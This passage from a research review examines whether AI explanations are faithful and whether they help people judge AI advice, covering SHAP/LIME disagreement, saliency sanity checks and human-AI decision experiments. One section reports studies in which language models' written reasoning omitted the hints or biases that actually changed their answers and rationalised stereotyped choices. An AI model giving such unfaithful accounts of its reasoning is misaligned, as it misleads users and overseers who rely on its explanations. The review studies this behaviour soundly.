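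Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. For the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words.

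When LIME and a version of SHAP both scored whole patches of a photograph, their rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.90. Two methods that scored single pixels produced rankings with almost no correlation (0.001).

Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know what to do. This matters for social bias because a bank could report whichever explanation it preferred, and no one could show that it was wrong. Krishna and colleagues also note that explanations can be used for "fairwashing", making a biased model look fair.

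Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is faulty. LIME describes how the model behaves near one application, while SHAP compares the application with the average one, so both can be right even when they differ. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually wrong to ask which method is correct, because each defines importance differently. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlations between inputs are enough to cause disagreement even when the inputs do not interact, and it looks for regions of the data where methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that its explanations agree more. But agreement is weak evidence that a model is fair, because two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

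Scores can also change when the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that feature attributions can differ between kinds of model that make the same predictions. Attributions can also change when developers retrain one kind of model from a different random starting point. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that if two inputs are strongly correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties. In their credit example, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrained models and the ratio of debt to income first in the other half. Rankings were unstable for 68% of 77 public datasets.

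Caraker and colleagues conclude that audits that use SHAP to detect proxy discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated, as proxies are by definition. An auditor might find that postcode ranks near the top for a bank's model this year and near the bottom for next year's, although both models refuse the same people. They propose averaging the SHAP scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. This produces a stable ranking, but it describes the group of models and not necessarily the one the bank uses.

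### Heat maps that ignore the model

A more basic problem with saliency maps is that some barely depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a model has learned should look very different in both tests.

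Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, but the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, had changed. Someone judging such a map by eye would probably find it convincing because it highlights the bird, even if the model had learned nothing about birds.

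Later researchers questioned how much failing the test proves. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, and results vary with the task and the network. Integrated Gradients passes if the test takes the signs of its scores into account. Passing also proves little, because a map can change when the model changes and still highlight the wrong things.

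Comparisons with experts are harder to interpret. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven saliency methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. The maps may have misdescribed the models, or they may have correctly shown that the models relied on the wrong parts of the image.

### Looking for a flaw nobody suspects

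Explanations of the wolf classifier showed that it relied on snow, which was easy to see and obviously irrelevant. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also reveal flaws that nobody suspects.

They built flawed models on purpose. For one, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, so the model learned to associate the tag with that age group. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the cue changed its answer to the one associated with that cue at least 85% of the time. They then tested heat maps, rankings of influential training images, and a method that scores how much a model relies on concepts the user chooses.

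The heat maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it. They did not reliably reveal the flaw in images without the tag, which are what someone would examine if they did not know what to look for. No method worked well for the blurred background. The heat maps also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to say on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had not been warned about possible flaws, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds, so explanations created some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those shown the concept scores rejected it, with a median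 rating of 2. All these results concern images, and a misleading item in a table of ten inputs may be easier to spot.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may detect unknown flaws. It compares explanations from models with and without the flaw, but a bank checking its only model has no model without the flaw to compare it with.

Direct tests can find such flaws without an explanation. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained models to diagnose five conditions from chest X-rays with the lungs blacked out. The models still distinguished patients with a condition from those without it far better than chance. Models trained on complete X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. Some signs of disease appear outside the lungs, and an enlarged heart is one of the five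 conditions, but the pattern held for all five. The researchers had to know which part of the image should matter, but did not have to guess what the models were using.

### Explanations that serve some groups worse

An explanation method can be accurate on average but poor for a minority. Suppose a bank's model is explained using a simpler model that gives the same answer for 95% of 800 men but only 80% of 200 women. The two models agree for 92% of people overall, but a woman's explanation is four times as likely as a man's to come from a simpler model that gets the bank's decision wrong in her case.

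Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, found gaps of this kind in data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. Explanations matched the model significantly better for some groups than for others, although training methods designed to protect the worst-served group narrowed the gap in some settings.

*A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) found a related problem in a system that rates surgeons from videos and highlights the moments behind each rating. The highlights matched those chosen by trained human raters better for some groups of surgeons than for others, with differences between novices and experts, for example. Training the system on human highlights reduced the difference. But the study measured agreement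 with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

People who claim that explanations make AI fairer often overlook such problems. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types. They found that many of the claims were vague or simplistic, lacked a stated idea of what fairness requires, or were poorly matched to what the methods can do. They recommend treating explanations as one tool among many and specifying which method is meant to help whom with which aspect of fairness.

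### Written reasons that leave out the cause

A language model's written rationale contains no scores to check, so researchers test it by changing a detail in the prompt that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes but the rationale doesn't mention that detail, the rationale has left out a cause of the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions and nudged them towards a wrong answer, either with worked examples in which the correct option was always "A" or with a remark from the user suggesting an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of reasoning task. The models argued for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the nudge.

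The researchers also tested the models for social stereotypes. They gave the models ambiguous stories about two people from different groups and asked which person had done something, such as trying to buy drugs. Each story included weak evidence about both people, which the researchers then swapped between them. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer after the swap. But the models often chose the person who fitted the stereotype both times, and their explanations cited the evidence when it supported that choice and discounted it when it did not.

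More capable models still leave causes of their answers out of their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and tested models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs of honesty. The hints were artificial and the questions were exam-style, but Arcuschin and colleagues found the same kind of omission in loan decisions, which are much closer to real use.

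Self-explanations can help observers predict a model's behaviour, as Mayne and colleagues found, and still omit a bias. The religious preference in the loan test changed few decisions, so an observer who believed the rationales and didn't know about the preference would still predict most decisions correctly.

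## Models of how people weigh an explanation

Two theories of how people respond to explanations make opposite predictions. In one, readers take a convincing explanation as a sign that the AI's advice is right, so better explanations will lead them to accept more wrong advice; in the other, they use explanations to check the advice, so better explanations will help them reject it when it is wrong. A third approach measures how far readers' decisions fall short of the best possible ones, without a theory of how they respond.

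### Fluency as a sign of accuracy

Suppose the bank's model is right 73% of the time, the figure that Khanna and colleagues use in their theory of persuasion. A loan officer with no view of her own should then be 73% confident in its advice. She reads a fluent explanation and assumes that a text this good is twice as likely when the advice is right as when it is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, her confidence becomes:

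(0.73 × 2) / (0.73 × 2 + 0.27) = 0.84

But if the model's explanations are just as fluent when its advice is wrong, the quality of the text is no evidence that the advice is right. In that case she should have used 1 instead of 2, and the advice is still only 73% likely to be right.

Khanna and colleagues generalise this to a doctor choosing among n possible diagnoses. The doctor's belief in the one that the AI recommends is:

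p × 0.73 × e^(λq) / [p × 0.73 × e^(λq) + (1 − p) × 0.27 / (n − 1)]

Here p is how likely the doctor considered that diagnosis before seeing the advice, q is how good the explanation seems on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway this doctor. The factor e^(λq) corresponds to the 2 in the loan example.

The formula also covers readers who already have an opinion. Suppose the officer refuses only applicants she thinks are more likely than not to default. She gives one applicant a 20% chance of defaulting, and the model predicts default. The advice alone raises her estimate to 40%, so she still approves the loan. A fluent explanation that doubles the weight of the advice raises her estimate to 57%, and she refuses. The explanation corrects her if the applicant would have defaulted, but it overturns a sound judgement if the applicant would have repaid. The theory predicts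 that explanations help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong. Khanna and colleagues tested this prediction on medical students.

One weakness of the formula is that e^(λq) can never fall below 1, so even a terrible explanation cannot lower the reader's confidence. It therefore cannot account for the students who stopped trusting the classifier after they saw snow highlighted in a picture of a wolf.

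The theory also assumes that explanations of right and wrong advice are equally good on average. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how much written justifications help readers, mostly other language models, tell right answers from wrong ones. With justifications from an early version of a model called Tulu, these model readers rejected 72% of the wrong school arithmetic answers they had accepted without a justification. The figure fell to 60% after developers trained Tulu further on examples of preferred responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes justifications of wrong answers look more convincing. The assumption is therefore too strong for arithmetic, where a reader can find the faulty step, but the training made it closer to the truth. In a small human test on harder problems, 19 students judged 84% of answers correctly without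 justifications and 81% with them.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one. People can trust the AI, do the task alone or check the AI's answer, and they choose whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

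In an invented example, an AI that is right 80% of the time says which exit leads out of a large maze. Solving the maze without help takes four minutes. Checking the AI's answer takes half a minute if the AI has drawn a path, and three minutes if it has written directions ("left, up, right"). Anyone who finds a mistake must then solve the maze, which adds 0.8 minutes on average. Each minute counts as one point of effort, and solving or checking always leads to the right answer.

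| | Average minutes | Value if a right answer earns 10 points | Value if it earns 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the AI | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Solve the maze alone | 4 | 6 | 26 |
| Check written directions | 3.8 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Trace the drawn path | 1.3 | 8.7 | 28.7 |

When a right answer earns 10 points, people with no explanation or only written directions do best by trusting the AI, so they accept all its mistakes, but the drawn path makes checking worthwhile. At 30 points, trusting the AI is the worst option, and people should catch its mistakes with or without an explanation. The same is true of an easy maze that takes one minute to solve, because solving it alone is worth 9 points even at the lower reward.

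An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran maze experiments that largely supported this prediction. They think many earlier studies found no such benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one of those studies, participants answered questions about a passage, and the AI's explanation was about as demanding to read as the passage.

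In lending, the officer does the work of checking the model's output, but the applicant gains most from it. A wrong refusal denies the applicant a loan but may have no consequences for the officer, especially as the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. An officer with a long queue may have good reasons of her own to trust the model.

Both theories may be right about different features of an explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants overrelied less when sources were cited or when wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. A citation makes an answer easier to check, whereas a fuller explanation may only make it seem more authoritative.

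Making an AI's answers easier to check does not always make people more sceptical of them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about a document faster when they also saw either relevant passages or an AI-written explanation, and neither aid made them less accurate. But compared with seeing the document alone, the passages lowered people's reliance on the AI and the explanations raised it.

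### Answers that nobody can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can check the answer. They compare mazes to a class of problems in computer science that are very slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. Even a maze allows only half of the check, because a path that runs through a wall shows that this route fails but leaves open whether another route exists. How much an explanation helps also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them is little help, but the shortest paths to all three would be enough to check the answer.

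A recidivism score, which estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, is as hard to check as a loan forecast. A judge can confirm the age and previous arrests listed in an explanation but still not know what the defendant will do, because that depends partly on chance and on circumstances that aren't on file. An absurd reason could still show that a score is wrong, but Fok and Weld expect this to be rare, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A model can also give a correct score for a bad reason, and a judge who rejects that score makes a mistake.

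Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer. In all five results where people could check it, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern fits their theory but is a weak test of it, because they classified the explanations after the studies had reported their results.

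### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Chance also makes it hard to say when someone has relied on an AI appropriately. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. The usual definition judges reliance by the outcome, so the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and overridden it in the other, although she could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the officer's strategy, and call reliance appropriate when the AI is more likely than she is to be right.

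Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a calculation. In an invented example, an officer and the bank's model disagree about 100 applications, 50 from employees and 50 from self-employed people. The model is right about 45 of the employees and 15 of the self-employed, and the officer is right about the rest. Always following the model would give 60 correct decisions. The best strategy is to follow it for employees and override it for the self-employed, which gives 80.

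The officer follows the model for 40 employees and 20 self-employed people, choosing at random within each group, and gets about 64 decisions right. Someone who followed the model equally often, but in the best cases, would get 76 right. The officer loses 4 correct decisions because she follows the model 60 times instead of 50, which Guo and colleagues call "reliance loss". She loses another 12 because she follows it in the wrong cases, which they call "discrimination loss", using "discrimination" to mean telling cases apart, not unfair treatment.

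They applied this method to an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, in which explanations had failed to help. The original researchers had blamed overreliance. People did follow the AI slightly too often, but this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so general warnings to trust it less would probably have helped little. The main calculation compared people with an ideal decision-maker who in effect knew every answer. No one could meet that standard, but a less demanding version led to the same conclusion.

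How often people follow an AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its advice. They could be right in anywhere from a third of cases to all of them.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation computed only from the model's inputs and output. Someone who had the whole application and the model's advice, and knew exactly how both related to repayment, would learn nothing from SHAP scores. Real officers fall far short of this ideal, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) stresses that such benchmarks do not assume that people reason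 ideally. But the proof implies that such an explanation can help only by getting people to make better use of the information they already have.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the answer. An officer cannot verify from a high score for "low income" whether an applicant will repay, but the score might prompt the officer to check the file to see why the applicant's income is low. However, the score discouraged the officers who overlooked parental leave from checking.

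The proof does not apply to explanations that add new information. This may be why Zhu and colleagues could not make mistakes easier to spot by rewording justifications, but could by adding results from outside fact-checking or from comparisons with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

### The net effect

Whichever theory is right, simple arithmetic links the benefits and harms of explanations to their average effect. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. People's overall accuracy is a times their accuracy in those cases, plus (1 − a) times their accuracy in the rest. Suppose explanations raise the first accuracy by G percentage points and lower the second by L. Subtracting overall accuracy without explanations from overall accuracy with them gives:

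net effect = a × G − (1 − a) × L

If G is 5, L is 15 and the AI is right 75% of the time, the net effect is (0.75 × 5) − (0.25 × 15) = 0. A study that reported only the average would show no effect from explanations, although people got 15 more decisions wrong in every 100 cases where the AI erred. With the same G and L, the net effect would be +3 points if the AI were right 90% of the time and −3 if it were right 60% of the time. The small average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis could reflect weak effects or strong ones that nearly cancel out.

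*On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) finds that blind trust can raise accuracy, and the formula shows when this happens. Suppose a decision has two options, and explanations make people follow the AI d percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Then G and L both equal d, and the net effect is (2a − 1) × d, which is positive for any AI that is right more than half the time.

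This is roughly what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw written explanations and its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. The second group followed correct advice about 9.5 points more often and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often, for a net gain of about 5 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews shows this more clearly. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The AI was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more would have raised their accuracy.

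The formula also applies to each social group separately. Suppose explanations add 5 points to officers' accuracy when the bank's model is right and subtract 10 when it is wrong, regardless of the applicant's sex. If the model is right for 90% of men and 60% of women, explanations raise officers' accuracy by 3.5 points for men and lower it by 1 point for women, even though officers respond to the explanations in the same way for both sexes.

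## Experiments on accuracy and reliance

To test these theories, researchers randomly assign participants to see the AI's advice either with an explanation or alone. If the groups are large enough, researchers can attribute a clear difference between the groups' answers to the explanations. Participants are mostly students or people recruited online. Most of the questions have known answers, so researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice.

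### More agreement, right or wrong

Early results were discouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer law-school admission questions. They used an AI about as accurate as the participants, because people with a much better AI do best by copying it. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy. Adding explanations didn't improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

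*To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites this experiment and four other studies to support the broader claim that when an AI is wrong, people who see its advice with an explanation still make poorer decisions on average than they would with no AI. So explanations don't cancel the harm that wrong advice does, though a comparison with no AI can't show whether they add to it.

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a simulated radiology task and in Coloured Trails, a board game that researchers use to study decisions. Explanations did not reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice from a machine, in either task and sometimes increased it. Yet participants who saw explanations finished sooner and were often more accurate.

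Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied the question in a real competition rather than a laboratory. MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, had to decide which entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge should advance to the next round. For the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 of the entries. Of these evaluators, 72 were classed as experts and 156 as community screeners, though press reports call them all experienced. The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Evaluators worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

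Evaluators who received either kind of advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. The rationales made no difference when the AI recommended passing an entry or failing it on objective grounds. When it recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Experts were swayed as much as non-experts. One possible explanation is that evaluators can check a factual objection against the application but can judge a subjective one only by how well it is written.

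Lane and colleagues also tracked evaluators' mouse clicks. Those who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds overrode it more often, especially when it came with a rationale. Close reading may make people more critical, but clicking was not randomly assigned, and evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

It is less clear whether the decisions got better or worse. There was no independent record of which proposals deserved to advance, so the researchers used the judgement of an expert panel as the right answer. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later account covering 3,002 decisions, reports that evaluators in both AI conditions did better than those without AI, and that rationales raised compliance without further improving quality. A newer version,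 as described by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales were particularly likely to follow advice to reject, and so turned down more entries that the panel would have advanced. Rationales made people more compliant in all the versions, but the versions differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice.

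The overall agreement rates complicate this a little. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the newer version, reports that evaluators who had no AI agreed with its recommendations 54% of the time, while both groups that had it agreed roughly 75% of the time. If rationales made evaluators follow more rejections but left total agreement about the same, the evaluators must have followed fewer recommendations to pass. The rationales would then have made them more negative, not simply more willing to follow the AI. A loan officer who reacted this way would refuse more creditworthy applicants.

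### Feeling that one understands

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment on why explanations make people defer to AI. The researchers asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own, and 102 of them also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The model was originally 98% accurate, so to get enough errors to study, the researchers altered its inputs until it was right on only half the cars.

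Over the 12 cars, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once on average and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate. Afterwards they rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the result.

Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the ratings and the decisions. Explanations increased people's sense that they understood the AI. On its own, this sense went with fewer wrong switches (coefficient −0.26). But people who felt they understood the AI also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs went with more wrong switches. Together the two beliefs contributed +0.43, for a net link of +0.17. Feeling that they understand the AI may make people more careful, but it also reassures them, and in this study the reassurance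 was stronger.

The study's weakness is that the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not feelings. Someone who likes AI in general may call it clear, competent and responsible, and also follow it, without any of these attitudes causing the others. The randomised comparison gave much less striking results. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with wrong switches. This amounts to about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over 12 cars, a difference that chance could produce in a sample of 200. The effect on right switches was smaller, at less than 0.1 per person.

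Matschak and colleagues' results suggest that people who felt they understood the AI made more right switches as well as more wrong ones. The overall link with felt understanding was 0.174 for right switches and 0.173 for wrong ones. Switching more in both directions gains nothing with an AI that is right half the time, but it would have improved people's scores with the original model. Matschak and colleagues also see an asymmetry, in which explanations increase people's reliance on the AI without helping them recognise when it is right. The separate effects of trust and responsibility fit this reading, since they were significant only for wrong switches, but the overall links do not.

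### Reasons, probabilities and the kind of task

An interface can also show the model's confidence in each prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared this with showing explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, where people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Confidence scores, unlike explanations, helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right. But the scores didn't make people's final answers more accurate, since knowing that the model's confidence is low only helps someone who has information the model lacks.

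Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested explanations and probabilities on two tasks. In one, participants solved intelligence-test puzzles by choosing which of eight options filled the missing panel in a grid of nine. In a preliminary experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a heat map or a written explanation. They could change their answer after each addition.

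Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 when they saw the answer and rose to 3.81 only after the explanation, so the explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who had been least confident at the start adopted its answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had been most confident. Explanations were no more useful when the AI was wrong than when it was right, though an experiment with 27 people could easily miss such a difference.

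The main puzzle experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students with no AI got 24.6% right, those who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5%, and those who also saw a heat map got 55.0%. Of the other two groups, one saw a written explanation from a language model and the other saw the AI's estimated probability for every possible answer.

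In the other task, 80 students in four groups answered law-school admission questions. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten. One group read explanations written by human experts on the test.

| Task and what people saw besides the AI's answer | Accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
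| Law questions: nothing more | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Law questions: written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Law questions: expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Law questions: probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people who read written explanations corrected the fewest of the AI's mistakes (13 out of 80), and people who saw probabilities corrected the most (30 out of 80). Each of these groups had only 20 people, who saw four wrong answers each, so the comparison depends heavily on a few individuals. This makes the result weaker support for the view that fluent reasons hide errors than the first version of the paper suggested.

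The first version reported a highly significant difference in correction rates between the groups, but the test statistic, 50.55, was identical to the one given for accuracy, which suggests a mistake. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, no longer refers to persuasion and gives a p-value of .055 for correction rates across the conditions. If the interfaces made no difference, gaps at least this large would turn up in about one in 18 experiments, just short of the usual standard of one in 20. The rates of 16.2% and 37.5% are the same in both versions, but the revision presents them only as a description of this sample.

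The probabilities also showed which of the other seven answers the AI rated most likely, an advantage that has little to do with doubt. A correction counted only if the person picked the right answer from those seven, and someone who distrusted the top answer could try the second most likely.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would have been if the AI had decided the puzzles where its top answer was well ahead of the second, and the students who saw probabilities had decided the rest. The result was 69.5%, higher than any group achieved. They worked this out afterwards from existing answers and did not test the rule on new participants.

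On the law questions, by contrast, written explanations did best on all three measures, better even than those written by human experts. Probabilities did not help, partly because the language model often assigned wrong answers a probability close to 100%. Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations on the same kind of question, but they had used an older AI and different explanations.

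Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation has to suit the task. A law question is an argument in words, so a reader can compare a written explanation with the text and notice a step that doesn't follow. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate sentences about shapes back into shapes. This would also fit the theory that people check advice when checking is easy. But the puzzles and the law questions also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of these other differences.

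Vasconcelos and colleagues could learn more about the effort of checking an AI's answers because they used only one kind of task. Their five maze studies, with 731 participants in all, varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a right answer paid. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and higher pay made people more careful.

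The experiments with mazes and law questions are the best evidence that explanations can reduce automation bias in general users. But people can check the answers in both tasks, whereas a loan officer can't check a forecast. The results from the experiments with proposals and car prices are therefore probably closer to what she would do.

People's ratings were a better guide to performance here than the first version of the paper suggests, which calls trust and perceived clarity poor predictors. On the puzzles, people rated the probabilities highest for trust, clarity and understanding, and on the law questions they rated the written explanations highest. The groups given these were also the most accurate. Below the top group, ratings and accuracy no longer matched. On the law questions, people trusted the probabilities slightly more than the experts' explanations but did considerably worse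 with the probabilities.

### Pooled results

Single experiments are small and their tasks differ, so meta-analyses combine them. Haag searched three databases, followed citations and included 33 studies from 27 articles. All compared separate groups of people on questions with right and wrong answers.

Nearly all of the benefit of explained AI advice comes from the advice itself. Explained advice improved scores by an average of 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI (4,589 participants), and by 0.09 compared with the same advice without an explanation (7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person with no AI about 64 times in 100, and would outscore someone with unexplained advice between 52 and 53 times in 100.

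Even the small benefit may be overstated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which here means flaws in the research, such as failing to report how participants were assigned to groups or dropping some of them from the analysis. Explanations appeared to help more in studies with a higher risk of bias.

| Risk of bias in the study | Benefit of explanations over AI advice alone (standard deviations) |
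|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

In the studies at low risk, the result was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.04 to 0.14. That rules out a large average gain or loss but leaves room for a small gain. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but excluding them lowered the overall average to 0.07, which was no longer significant. The benefit over having no AI held up much better, and was larger in the low-risk studies than in those that raised some concerns.

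The average benefit did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and only the figure for feature attributions was significant on its own. There were too few data on examples and counterfactuals to conclude much about either. The interval for counterfactuals, for instance, ran from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag did not compare written rationales, so the analysis provides little evidence about the explanations that people now see most often.

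An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered nine articles. Haag reports that it also found a small benefit of explanations over AI advice alone, which was not statistically significant. Because the two analyses share some articles, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The studies added in the later analysis mainly narrowed the range of plausible effects around a value close to zero.

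When Haag removed five outliers, the average hardly changed, at 0.10, but the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Explanations apparently made little difference to accuracy in most of these experiments and a large difference in a few.

### Why average accuracy cannot settle the question

Explanations can improve decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Average accuracy can also rise slightly while people correct the AI less often. In the puzzle experiment, people who read written explanations were more accurate on average than people who saw only the AI's answer (57.0% to 53.5%), but they had the lowest correction rate of any group.

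In these experiments the researchers also set how often the AI was right, at half the time for the car prices and 60% of the time for the puzzles and the law questions. They needed the AI to make errors so they could study how people respond to them, but the average effect would be different for a bank whose model is right more often. Haag wanted to account for the AI's accuracy and the validity of the explanations when comparing studies, but too many articles left out the figures or were too similar to one another.

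Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. Okoone reports that rationales in the competition led evaluators to advance fewer weak entries but also to reject more promising ones. Suppose a loan officer deciding 100 applications wrongly approves 14 and wrongly refuses 10 without explanations. With explanations, she wrongly approves 7 and wrongly refuses 17. Her accuracy is 76% both times, but with explanations she refuses seven more people who would have repaid.

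If most of those seven belong to one ethnic group, social bias has increased as well. Experiments with mazes, puzzles and car prices can't measure this, because they involve no applicants to treat unfairly.

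## Experiments with doctors, medical students and patients

Unlike experiments with mazes or car prices, medical experiments can test whether expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, because doctors are trained in the decisions they make. These experiments can also test models that are wrong more often about patients of a particular age, sex or skin colour.

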